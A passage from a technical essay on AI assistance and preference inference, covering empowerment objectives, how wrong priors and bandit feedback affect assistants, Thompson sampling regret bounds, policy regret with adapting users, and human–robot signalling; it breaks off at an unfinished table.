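- The person is more likely to take an action the more it is worth to them, in the exponential form that many goal-inference methods also use.
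- Some pair of strategies for the person and the assistant can reach every state.
- The person's reward comes from a uniform distribution over a simplex. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, this means giving each state a weight, with the weights adding up to one and every such list of weights equally likely.

J is an average over this distribution, which Myers and colleagues call a prior in their appendix. They add that most other priors would require a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want. So the theorem replaces an informed prior with an even-handed one. The proof also relies on actions being evidence of the goal. Over a very long horizon, one action has no lasting effect on where the person ends up, so it predicts the distant future only by indicating which reward they are pursuing.

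A uniform prior can't be biased against woodworkers, which is an advantage for people whom the records describe badly. But what counts as uniform depends on how the designer describes the world. If the spare room has one empty state, one workshop state and 998 states that differ only in how the boxes are stacked, the uniform prior puts, on average, 99.8% of the weight on those 998 states.

### Preparing for any reward

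Another argument for doing without an informed prior is based on the worst case rather than the average. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that practise before they have a task. Such an agent learns a set of skills, or ways of behaving, by maximizing the mutual information between the skill it uses and the states it visits. It later finds out the reward and adapts.

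They describe behaviour by ρ, the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later visits discounted. If the agent starts from ρ and then learns that the reward is r, it moves to a new distribution ρ* that minimizes

regret of ρ* under r + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and stands for the cost of adapting. The theorem is that

min over ρ, max over r, of this minimized total = max over skill distributions of I(state; skill)

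and that the best starting point ρ is the average of the states visited by the skills that achieve the maximum.

For example, suppose an agent can spend all its time in either of two rooms. The best starting point is half its time in each, and moving fully to either room then takes 1 bit. An agent that starts with 90% of its time in the first room needs only 0.15 bits if the reward is there, but 3.3 bits if it is in the second. Because the theorem allows arbitrarily large rewards, in the worst case the agent must move all the way to the best behaviour. This leaves no regret, so only the number of bits needed to adapt matters. Minimizing the largest such number is again the problem that the redundancy-capacity theorem addresses, with ways of behaving in place of sources.

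The adaptation step is very idealized. It assumes that the agent learns the reward and can then move in one exact step to any achievable distribution over states. Eysenbach and colleagues say that this leaves out how the agent collects data, how it estimates the states it will visit, and how it should change its policy to visit different ones. The agent also cannot rely on choosing from its list of skills, because under a mild condition it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states. With ten states and four actions, it learns at most ten skills, while up to about a million behaviours may each be best for some reward.

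The theorem is also about an agent preparing for its own future task. In an assistance problem the reward belongs to someone else, and the assistant can't adapt to it until the person has somehow conveyed it.

### Influence over the wrong things

Critics object that empowerment counts options nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the resulting damage can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can switch on either the controls that lead to the goals or a board of seven useless toggles, but not both.

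With the toggles on, the person can flip one or none at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goal controls on, they can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore switches on the toggles, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem because unused options don't increase it, and someone pursuing one of the four goals never touches the toggles. But it can't distinguish a working drinks machine from one that serves tea to everyone who presses "coffee" and coffee to everyone who presses "tea". The person's choice completely determines the drink in both cases, so the mutual information is the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that no measure can detect such a swap if it ignores which outcome belongs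 to which goal.

One reply is to measure directly whether people could get what they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal if they tried)^ζ

The chance is lower for goals that take longer, and ζ is a number above 1, with a suggested value of 2. Four goals that the person is certain to attain immediately give 2 bits. With ζ = 2, four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, so reliable options score higher. The useless toggles and the swapped drinks machine both score badly because the chance of attaining each goal is zero.

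Heitzig and Potham's assistant holds no beliefs about what a person wants, but it still needs a list of possible goals and a behaviour model for each. Every goal on the list counts equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the measure is the logarithm of a success probability under a uniform prior. A designer who lists workshops for wood, metal and bicycles as three goals instead of one triples the weight on workshops. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an assistant could exploit the choice of list.

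### Commitments and obvious evidence

People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximized the family's options might get in the way of that decision. Similarly, someone expecting a lodger wants the room finished, but an assistant that keeps every possibility open will never finish it.

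Such an assistant also ignores evidence that anyone else would use. If the person says that a lodger is coming on Friday, their empowerment does not change, so the assistant does not act on the news. In the blocks task, a person trapped in the centre needed nearly twice as many steps when the assistant ignored the goal as when it inferred the goal from a short, correct list.

Du and colleagues propose combining goal inference with empowerment. They point out that when goal inference got stuck in their experiment, switching to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal. Deciding when to switch is difficult. If the assistant switches only when its posterior is uncertain, an overconfident prior will prevent the switch just when the person needs it. A trigger such as "the person has stopped moving" doesn't depend on the prior and would have worked in this experiment.

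### Effects on other people

Giving one person more control can take it away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids with an assistant, the person it helped and a bystander. They generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant and checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The share of layouts in which this happened was:

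| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the person's empowerment | Infers the person's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both approaches have this problem, but it is worse for goal inference when the assistant has more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing brought less benefit. Empowerment caused harm in other ways, for instance when an assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal.

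They also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. This version raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the ordinary version had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the reward of the person it was meant to help.

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, and it treats some losses to one person as too large for any gain to another to offset. Applying it would require a list of goals and a behaviour model for every bystander as well. So far they have worked out its consequences only in stylized situations.

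## What the assistant gets to see: how feedback sets the price of a wrong prior

An assistant that infers a person's goal depends on how the person reacts, while one that only widens their options can ignore those reactions. When the drinks assistant started with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of coffee, a tea person lost only about four drinks, because every morning they revealed which drink they had wanted. But most people react only to the drink they got, by thanking the assistant or leaving the cup on the desk, and never mention the other one.

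This is bandit feedback, which takes its name from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

### The silent tea drinker

Suppose the assistant is thanked for coffee on half of all mornings, whoever it serves. It is thanked for tea 90% of the time by someone who prefers tea and 10% of the time by someone who prefers coffee. Serving the preferred drink therefore earns an average of 0.4 more thanks per morning than serving the other one. Because both kinds of people give thanks for coffee equally often, the assistant can learn which kind it is serving only by serving tea.

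The assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 that this is a coffee person, and it plans for n mornings. To give tea its best chance, suppose a single cup would settle the matter for certain. Compared with serving only coffee, trying tea on the first morning then changes the expected total in two ways:

- With probability 0.01 this is a tea person, and the assistant gains 0.4 on every morning: 0.01 × 0.4 × n = 0.004n.
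- With probability 0.99 this is a coffee person, and the assistant loses 0.4 once: 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396.

The gain is larger only if n is more than 99. Over any shorter period, a Bayesian assistant serves coffee every morning and learns nothing. If it is wrong, it loses 0.4 thanks a morning, or 39 over 98 mornings. In general, the assistant tries tea only if the number of mornings exceeds the odds. At odds of a million to one, it would not try tea even if it had 2,700 years of mornings.

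One cup doesn't reliably show whether someone prefers tea, because a tea person sometimes fails to say thanks. Suppose the assistant permanently stops serving someone tea once their refusals equal or outnumber their thanks. It then keeps serving tea to only 80% of tea people, and it serves each coffee person an average of 1.125 cups of tea before it stops. This raises the break-even point to about 139 mornings.

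The assistant isn't miscalculating. The same arithmetic stopped an overconfident assistant from asking a question, and here the question is a cup of tea.

For comparison, suppose the person also mentioned each morning whether the other drink would have earned thanks. Over a year, the expected number of thanks lost, compared with always serving the right drink, would be:

| Starting odds on coffee | Both drinks judged: tea person | Both drinks judged: coffee person | Served drink judged: tea person | Served drink judged: coffee person |
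|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 99 to 1 | 1.6 | under 0.001 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 3.6 | under 0.001 | 146 | 0 |

A year is long enough to make trying tea worthwhile for the 99-to-1 assistant. But if the person refuses it on the first morning, the odds rise to 891 to 1 in favor of coffee, and too few mornings remain to justify trying tea again. About one tea person in nine gets coffee for the rest of the year, including those who say thanks at first and then refuse. At even odds, the silent assistant starts with tea to learn, so most of the loss falls on coffee people.

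A designer who doubts the 99-to-1 prior can start the assistant at even odds instead. With full feedback, a coffee person then gets 0.06 fewer thanks a year and a tea person gets 1 more. With bandit feedback, the coffee person gets 1 fewer and the tea person gets 16 more, so both effects are about sixteen times larger.

### Thompson sampling

Exact planning is rarely practical, so many systems use a simpler rule that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. Thompson sampling repeats three steps:

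1. Draw one goal at random from the posterior.
2. Take the action that would be best if that were the person's goal.
3. Observe the result and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

Thompson sampling picks each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. This was a poor idea in the spare room, where the assistant acted once, but when the assistant acts repeatedly, an occasional unlikely choice also serves as an experiment. At odds of 99 to 1 against tea, Thompson sampling has a 1% chance of serving tea each morning, so it has a 63% chance of trying tea at least once in 98 mornings, whereas an exact planner would never try it in that time.

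How much Thompson sampling loses under a bad prior was unclear until *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) worked out a case with two actions and two possible models of the rewards. The proof relies on the fact that if p is the probability currently assigned to the true model, the average value of 1/p after the next round is the same as its value now.

In the silent example with a tea person, 1/p starts at 100. After the first cup of tea, it falls to 12 if the person says thanks and rises to 892 if they don't, so its average stays at 100 (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 892). The evidence usually helps a lot, but one time in ten the person doesn't say thanks and the chance of serving tea drops to 1 in 892, which puts the next cup more than two years away on average.

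If p is the prior weight on the true model and T the number of rounds, Liu and Li's worst-case regret is of order

- √(T/p) when the prior is poor, meaning that p is small;
- √((1 − p)T) when the prior is good, meaning that p is close to 1.

They prove upper and lower bounds of both forms. The upper bounds also require that no single observation can change the odds too much. Over 10,000 rounds, a 99-to-1 prior gives regret of order 10 if it favours the true model and of order 1,000 if it favours the other. An even prior gives regret of order 141 whichever model is true.

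These figures show how regret scales and are not predictions. The proven lower bound for a poor prior is √(T/p) divided by about 238, so it guarantees a loss of only 4 where the formula gives 1,000. Regret still scales very differently than it does with full feedback. When the weight on the truth falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, √(T/p) becomes ten times larger, while Hedge's bound with full feedback, which grows with √(ln(1/p)), becomes only 1.4 times larger.

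The case behind the poor-prior lower bound has the same structure as the silent drinks example. One action has the same expected reward under both models, so only the other is informative. Even that action's expected reward differs only slightly between the models, so the assistant needs many trials to tell them apart. With 10,000 rounds and a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth, a tea person would thank the assistant for tea 53.5% of the time and a coffee person 46.5% of the time, while either would thank it for coffee 50% of the time.

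Switching to an expert method doesn't solve the problem. Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, a relative of Hedge for bandit feedback. If the designer tunes EXP4 to benefit as much from a good prior as Thompson sampling does, its worst-case bound depends on a poor prior in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors. Tuning it for a poor prior instead makes the bound grow only with √(ln(1/p)) but loses most of the benefit of a good prior.

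### What favouring one action costs

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proved that every method faces this trade-off. Suppose there are K actions and n rounds, and let Bᵢ be the most that the learner can lose compared with always taking action i. The lists of guarantees that some method can achieve are, up to constant factors, those in which every action i satisfies

Bᵢ ≥ the sum of n/Bⱼ over all the other actions j

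or Bᵢ is n, the most anyone can lose. The boundary of this set is the Pareto frontier, where improving the guarantee for one action must worsen it for another.

With 10,000 rounds and 10 actions, a learner that treats all actions equally has regret of order √(10,000 × 9) = 300. If the designer wants regret of at most 30 when a favourite action is best, then for at least one other action, the learner's regret when that action is best must be of order 9 × 10,000/30 = 3,000.

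The reason is that the learner has a budget of about 30 for losses from experiments. To detect that another action is better than the favourite by 0.3, it has to try that action about 1/0.3², or 11, times. If the action is in fact worse by 0.3, those trials lose about 3.3, so checking all nine alternatives uses up the budget. Detecting smaller differences would take more trials than the budget allows, so the learner may miss an action that is better by just under 0.3 and lose about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

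With full feedback the learner needs no such budget, since it sees how the alternatives would have done without taking them. Hutter and Poland showed in 2005 that a learner can then give each expert a prior weight w and keep its regret to order √(n × ln(1/w)). Leaving out constants, the two kinds of feedback compare as follows:

| What the learner sees | All ten treated equally | Favourite | Each of the other nine |
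|---|---|---|---|
| How every action would have done | 152 | 30 | 216 |
| How the chosen action did | 300 | 30 | 3,000 |

Under full feedback, favouring one action raises the regret for the others by less than half. Under bandit feedback, it multiplies it by ten.

*The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) calculates the exact frontier for two experts with full feedback, which is the setting of the original drinks example. Over 10,000 mornings, the best balanced strategy gets at most about 40 more drinks wrong than either "always coffee" or "always tea" would. A designer who is nearly sure of coffee can cut the excess over "always coffee" to one drink, and the excess over "always tea" then rises only to about 195. With bandit feedback, Lattimore's formula for two actions puts the excess over "always tea" on the order of 10,000, the total number of mornings.

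Koolen also found that setting prior weights isn't the best way to reach this frontier. With equal weights, the bound based on the logarithm of the prior is 83 drinks, about twice the 40 that can be achieved. So even with full feedback, a prior is only an approximate way to decide whom to protect.

Lattimore calls the bandit result "elegant, but disappointing". In the prediction problem, blending a recorded prior with a uniform one protected unusual people and kept nearly all the benefit of the assistant's confidence. The bandit result means that a designer can't do both with bandit feedback, so someone has to decide how much the typical person should lose on experiments to protect unusual people.

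### Small errors and short interactions

The cases so far involve a prior that is very wrong about one person. A designer might instead have a prior that is slightly wrong about the whole population, and only a few rounds with each user. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. The posterior's eventual convergence doesn't help when there are so few rounds.

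They measure the error by ε, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true prior and the assistant's prior give to any event. If 5% of people are tea people and the assistant assumes 1%, ε is 0.04. For H rounds with average rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

2H²ε

less than Thompson sampling with the true one, on average over people drawn from the true prior. The proof compares two assistants that differ only in their priors:

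- In each round, Thompson sampling acts on one draw from its posterior, so the probabilities with which the two assistants choose their actions differ by no more than their posteriors do.
- Averaged over what might have happened so far, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε.
- Over H rounds, the chance that the two assistants ever part company is therefore at most 2Hε.
- If they do, the difference in total reward is at most H.

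For five mornings and an ε of 0.04, the bound is 2 units out of a possible 5. No assistant can lose more than H in H rounds, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/(2H). With ε at 0.04, this happens from the thirteenth morning. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss is about H²ε/2, so nobody can improve the worst-case bound by more than a factor of about four. Those cases need far more actions than rounds and an ε far below 1/H.

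An assistant that plans exactly has a better guarantee. Replacing one prior with another changes the expected total reward of any fixed plan by at most Hε. The plan that is best under the wrong prior is therefore at most 2Hε worse than the plan that is best under the correct one. Over 98 silent mornings, this bound is 7.8 thanks.

The actual average loss in that example is only about 1.3 thanks, but as with the woodworkers, the average doesn't show how badly the assistant serves some people. The loss falls entirely on tea people, who each receive about 35 fewer thanks' worth of good drinks than they would from a planner with the right prior. Coffee people do slightly better with the wrong prior, because the assistant never experiments on them.

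### How bad a typical wrong prior is

Worst-case results may exaggerate the danger of a wrong prior, because the hardest problem changes with the number of rounds, T. In Liu and Li's poor-prior case, the two actions become harder to tell apart as T rises, whereas a real person's tastes don't depend on how long the designer plans to run the assistant. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the classical guarantees for Thompson sampling keep the problem fixed as T grows, and data then overcome any prior that gives weight to all the possibilities.

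Simulations in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) are consistent with this. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds for all four prior shapes tested, and the choice of prior mattered mainly at the start.

Cai and colleagues also prove a gentler bound for small errors. If the K actions have independent priors and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true prior to the assumed one is D for each action, the error adds at most

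√(K × D/2)

to the average regret per round. For two actions and a D of 0.01, that is 0.1 per round, however many rounds there are. Two priors this far apart can have a total variation distance of 0.1, at which the earlier bound is empty after five rounds.

The added regret may not shrink over time either. Cai and colleagues give an example in which it stays constant for the same reason as with the silent tea drinker: once the prior has ruled out an action, the assistant gathers no data that could reverse that. In a follow-up, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the same group warns that the usual guarantees assume a prior spread widely enough for every action to be adequately tried.

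Yet a good prior is useful because it rules actions out. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and the headlines leave only 20 articles with a real chance of being the best. Cai and colleagues' bound on the average regret per round is then 0.18, versus 0.59 for a bound that ignores the headlines. An assistant that tested every article thoroughly would spend much of its time on articles with little chance of being the best.

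Recent experiments suggest that moderately wrong priors do little harm. *ParetoBandit* (2026) tested a system that learns which language model should handle each request. With no prior, its median total regret was 78. A prior built from a single, unrepresentative set of questions reduced this to about 60, and making the system trust that prior ten times more reduced it to 58. Only priors that reversed the ranking of the models increased regret.

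*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) found the same dividing line. The best action succeeded 60% of the time and the next best 50%. The learner had records of 500 earlier trials of each and an allowance for how far off the records might be. When the records understated the best action's success rate but the allowance still let it rank first, regret grew only logarithmically and stayed below that of a learner without records. When the best action ranked behind the other even after the allowance, the learner chose the wrong action almost every time.

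The damage was smaller when the old records came from a learner that had itself avoided the action that looked bad. That left few records of the action, so the new learner gave them little weight. A designer could copy this effect by counting each old record as only a fraction of a record.

These results are good news for the average user, but a prior that ranks the actions correctly for most people ranks them in reverse for someone with the opposite taste. The 99-to-1 prior did this for the tea person, even if it described the population accurately.

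### Priors that language models bring with them

Language models make reversed rankings more likely, because they have expectations about actions that no designer chose. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three small or inexpensive models a simple task with three actions, each of which always paid the same amount. In one version, the models recommended clothes to a user whose tastes and climate the prompt described. The names of the clothes either pointed to the best action or, after the researchers swapped two of them, to the worst. Regret on a scale from 0 (always the best action) to 1 (always the worst) was:

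| Learner | Helpful names | Misleading names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful names, all three models did better than UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours actions it has tried less often. With misleading names, they often settled on a poor action without discovering the rewards of the others, though Gemini was much less affected in the other versions of the task. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

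Austin and colleagues then added a warning to the prompt that the names might mislead. The warning usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The models also explored more when the rewards were negative numbers, even when the differences between the actions were the same. So a designer who reports every result as a positive score may be encouraging the model to stick with its first choice.

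The prompt's wording also matters when a language model supplies guesses to a conventional learner. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), the learner treated a model's predictions about untried actions as extra data. A prompt written for the task cut regret by 19% in news recommendation, while a generic prompt made regret higher than it was without predictions.

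A wrong prior is easier to correct when people choose from several options, since each choice is evidence about all of them. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a language model to estimate what a new user would pay for things like a shorter journey, and turned the answers into a prior. Across seven sets of survey and travel data, this prior predicted the user's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed one. On three of the seven, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

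The language model greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each estimate, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the learner adapted as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad spread. They got a similar result when they asked the model the same question eight times and used the variation in its answers to measure uncertainty. The answers varied much less than the model's information about the user justified.

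A designer can sometimes improve the feedback instead of the prior. The drinks assistant could occasionally bring both tea and coffee and see which one the person takes. If those choices were as reliable as the wishes in the original example, four choices of tea in a row would again overturn odds of 99 to 1. The designer would have to schedule these tests in advance, because an assistant with odds of a million to one in favor of coffee would calculate that bringing tea as well was a waste.

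## When the person adapts to the assistant

In the last section, the person's reaction to a drink depended only on the drink. Real people also respond to an assistant's past behavior. Someone who has dismissed enough bad suggestions stops reading any of them, and someone who finds that a robot responds to pointing will point more often. If the assistant had acted differently, the person would have too, which makes it harder to judge how well the assistant did.

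### Policy regret

Ordinary regret doesn't account for these reactions. It scores the alternative "always serve tea" by keeping each morning as it happened and changing only that morning's drink. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this describes an impossible situation, in which the person reacts to the drinks the assistant actually served while the assistant earns the reward for serving tea.

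Suppose an assistant begins with an intrusive suggestion, and the person ignores the assistant from then on. Nothing the assistant does later has any effect, so on each later day every alternative action would have done equally badly. Its ordinary regret over those days is therefore zero, even though its first action is the reason it can no longer help.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which takes account of how the person would have reacted to the alternative. Let rₜ be the reward in round t, which may depend on all the assistant's actions so far. The two measures against a fixed action a are:

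- ordinary regret: the sum over rounds of rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)
- policy regret: the sum over rounds of rₜ(a, …, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

They are equal if the person doesn't react to earlier actions. Otherwise, a learner may have to choose between them, as Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. In an example similar to theirs, someone enjoys a change of drink but needs time to get used to it. After three mornings of the same drink, the same again is worth ½ and the other drink is worth 1. If the last three drinks were not all the same, neither drink is worth anything. Over a year, ignoring the first few mornings, two schedules compare as follows:

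| Schedule | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee every morning | 182 | 182 | 0 |
| Change the drink every third morning | 122 | −30 | 61 |

If the assistant serves coffee every morning, tea would have been worth 1 on any single morning, so ordinary regret compares the 182 earned with 365. But an assistant that always served tea would also have earned 182. The schedule with the lower ordinary regret leaves the person a third worse off.

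No method can keep policy regret low for every possible person. If a learner has some chance p of opening with an action the person never forgives, its average loss over T rounds is pT, while repeating a different action from the start would have led to no loss.

A guarantee is possible if the person reacts only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of τ rounds and treats the block's average reward as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect what the learner did before. If the original method has regret R(J) over J rounds, Arora and colleagues show that its policy regret in blocks is at most

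τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

For a bandit learner whose ordinary regret grows as √T, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), and later work showed that no method can improve on this rate in general. With 10,000 rounds, a person who reacts to the last three actions, and a learner with R(J) = √J, blocks of 71 rounds give a bound of about 1,340. If the person does not react to earlier actions, the bound with these blocks is still about 900, compared with 100 for the original learner.

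People who adapt gradually are less of a problem. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that ordinary and policy regret both stay low when both players learn by stable rules, meaning that a few recent observations change their behaviour only slightly. Hedge is one such rule. The result doesn't cover someone who gives up on the assistant after one bad suggestion.

### Learning to understand each other

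Policy regret treats the person as a fixed rule for reacting to the assistant. In an assistance game, the person wants the assistant to succeed and may change how they signal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare the two players with the best pair they could have been. In each of T rounds:

1. The person sees their preference for that round and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds.
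3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The person's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each of the person's actions. The preferences can come in any order, as long as nature fixes them all before play begins. Assistance regret is

c × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

where c would ideally be 1. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in a reasonable time but guarantee low regret only for c = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is therefore for slightly less than 5,700.

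The best pair of options is hard to find, and choosing them one at a time can miss it. Suppose a person has two buttons for ordering lunch and six preferences that come up equally often. Box 1 suits preferences 1 to 3, box 2 suits 4 to 6, and box 3 suits 2 to 5. The assistant chooses which box each button brings, and the person then presses a button that brings a suitable box, if there is one. A greedy assistant, which picks the box that adds the most preferences at each step, starts with box 3. That box suits four preferences, and either of the others adds only one more, for a total of five. Boxes 1 and 2 together suit all six.

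With k buttons, the greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. Adding the best k boxes would close the whole shortfall, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. Each greedy choice then leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, and k choices leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is less than 1/e. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method, but it relies on the same diminishing returns and has the same 63% guarantee.

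Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to do better in general, or even to tell whether some k boxes suit everyone or no k boxes suit much more than 63%. A fast learner with a higher c could settle this question. A computer would run the learner on preferences drawn at random from the puzzle, then check whether any pair of policies it tried scored well above 63%. When some k boxes did suit everyone, this test would often detect it, and it would never give a false "yes". That would imply RP = NP, which means that fast randomized algorithms of this kind could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Hardly any computer scientist believes they can.

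The limit matters only for large problems. Two buttons and three boxes allow only nine assistant policies, so a computer can try them all.

For the two to learn together, the person works out a good pair of policies from past preferences, follows their own policy from that pair, and changes plan only about √T times. The assistant runs a separate bandit learner for each of the person's actions. These learners need low tracking regret so that they can adapt when the person changes plan. Their tracking regret is about √(Tp) for p changes, so it is about T^(3/4) for √T changes.

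If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the person can use it to announce each change and spell out the assistant's new policy. The assistant then doesn't have to relearn by trial and error, and regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. With four actions each and 10,000 rounds, announcing a change takes 14 actions and spelling out the new policy takes another four.

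The rates leave out large constants. When the person and the assistant have four actions each, the bound without a code is multiplied by at least 16, so it exceeds T, the total number of rounds, until T passes about 65,000. The assistant's part of the method is realistic because the assistant needs to know only its own actions and rewards, but the person has to run an optimization algorithm that uses every past preference. Real people might do something similar by keeping to a convention and rarely changing it, but the proof doesn't cover that behavior.

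The assistant also has to see the reward after each round. If it sees only which of two buttons the person presses, it may be unable to tell someone who presses left for tea from someone who presses left for coffee. If neither ever changes their habits, any assistant is right only half the time on average across the two.

The guarantee also fails if the preferences can depend on earlier play. With three preferences and two signals, the loss can be at least one sixth per round. The two players make their random choices independently, so there is always some preference that they convey with a probability of one half or less. An opponent who has watched them can pick that preference every round, so on average they are right at most half the time. But whichever preference turns out to be rarest comes up in at most a third of the rounds, so a pair that ignored it would have been right in at least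 two thirds. With ten preferences and nine signals, the same argument gives a loss of 0.4 per round.

People's tastes shift with what an assistant offers them, but rarely in the most damaging way possible. Neither the guarantee nor the impossibility result covers these milder reactions.

### Reading actions as signals

Learning a convention this way takes many rounds, but two players who reason about each other can sometimes find one immediately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how with their block-building game. The person adds a block to a stack of two, and then the robot does. The wide shape needs two side blocks, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1, so the totals are:

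| Person's block, then robot's | Person wants wide | Person wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone, so someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block. As explained earlier, a side block then raises the robot's probability of the wide shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the robot always builds the tall shape.

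A pragmatic robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would react. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in four steps:

1. Work out how a person would build alone.
2. Work out how a literal robot would respond to each move, allowing it to make occasional mistakes.
3. Work out which move would get the best result from that literal robot under each goal.
4. Interpret the actual move as coming from someone who chose it in this way.

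Take a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape. After a side block, the literal robot's posterior is one third. With a moderate rate of mistakes, it answers a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person can therefore expect these scores:

| Person's move | Person wants wide | Person wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side block | 0.68 | 1.32 |
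| Top block | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The side block is now the best move only for the wide shape, and the top block only for the tall one. If the person always makes the best move, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's posterior on the wide shape to 1. This holds for any prior above zero, because even a slight chance of the wide shape makes the literal robot a little more likely to build it after a side block than after a top block. That difference depends on the literal robot's occasional mistakes when the prior is below one third. Without them, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did, and the person would have no reason to signal.

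This solution requires every goal to have a signalling move that is not also the best move for another goal, which is impossible if there are more goals than moves. Signalling must also not hinder progress toward the goal. It doesn't here, because someone who wants the tall shape needs a top block anyway and can place it first.

If the prior is low, the person must also be sensitive to very small differences in expected score. Suppose the odds that the person picks the better of two moves are e^(β × the difference in expected score). At a prior of 0.2, a side block brings the robot's posterior above one half if β is more than about 2.7. At a prior of 0.01, someone who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 points by starting with the top block, so β has to be more than about 270 for a side block to have the same effect.

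The robot can avoid this problem by assuming perfect precision and treating a side block as "wide" and a top block as "tall". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose an algorithm that does this in a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player. The robot's choice then no longer depends on how low its prior was, but it depends completely on the assumption that the person is signalling.

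### If the person isn't signalling

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined what happens when this assumption is wrong. They proved that, in any game where person and robot share one payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. signalling person, pragmatic robot
2. signalling person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
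4. literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof has three short steps. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a signalling person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal robot does. A signalling person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Finally, a literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic robot does. Taking a signalling person literally is therefore never worse than reading signals into a literal person's actions.

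In the block game, suppose the robot's prior on the wide shape is 0.1. The average scores depend on whether that prior is right:

| Pair | 10% of people want wide | 50% of people want wide |
|---|---|---|
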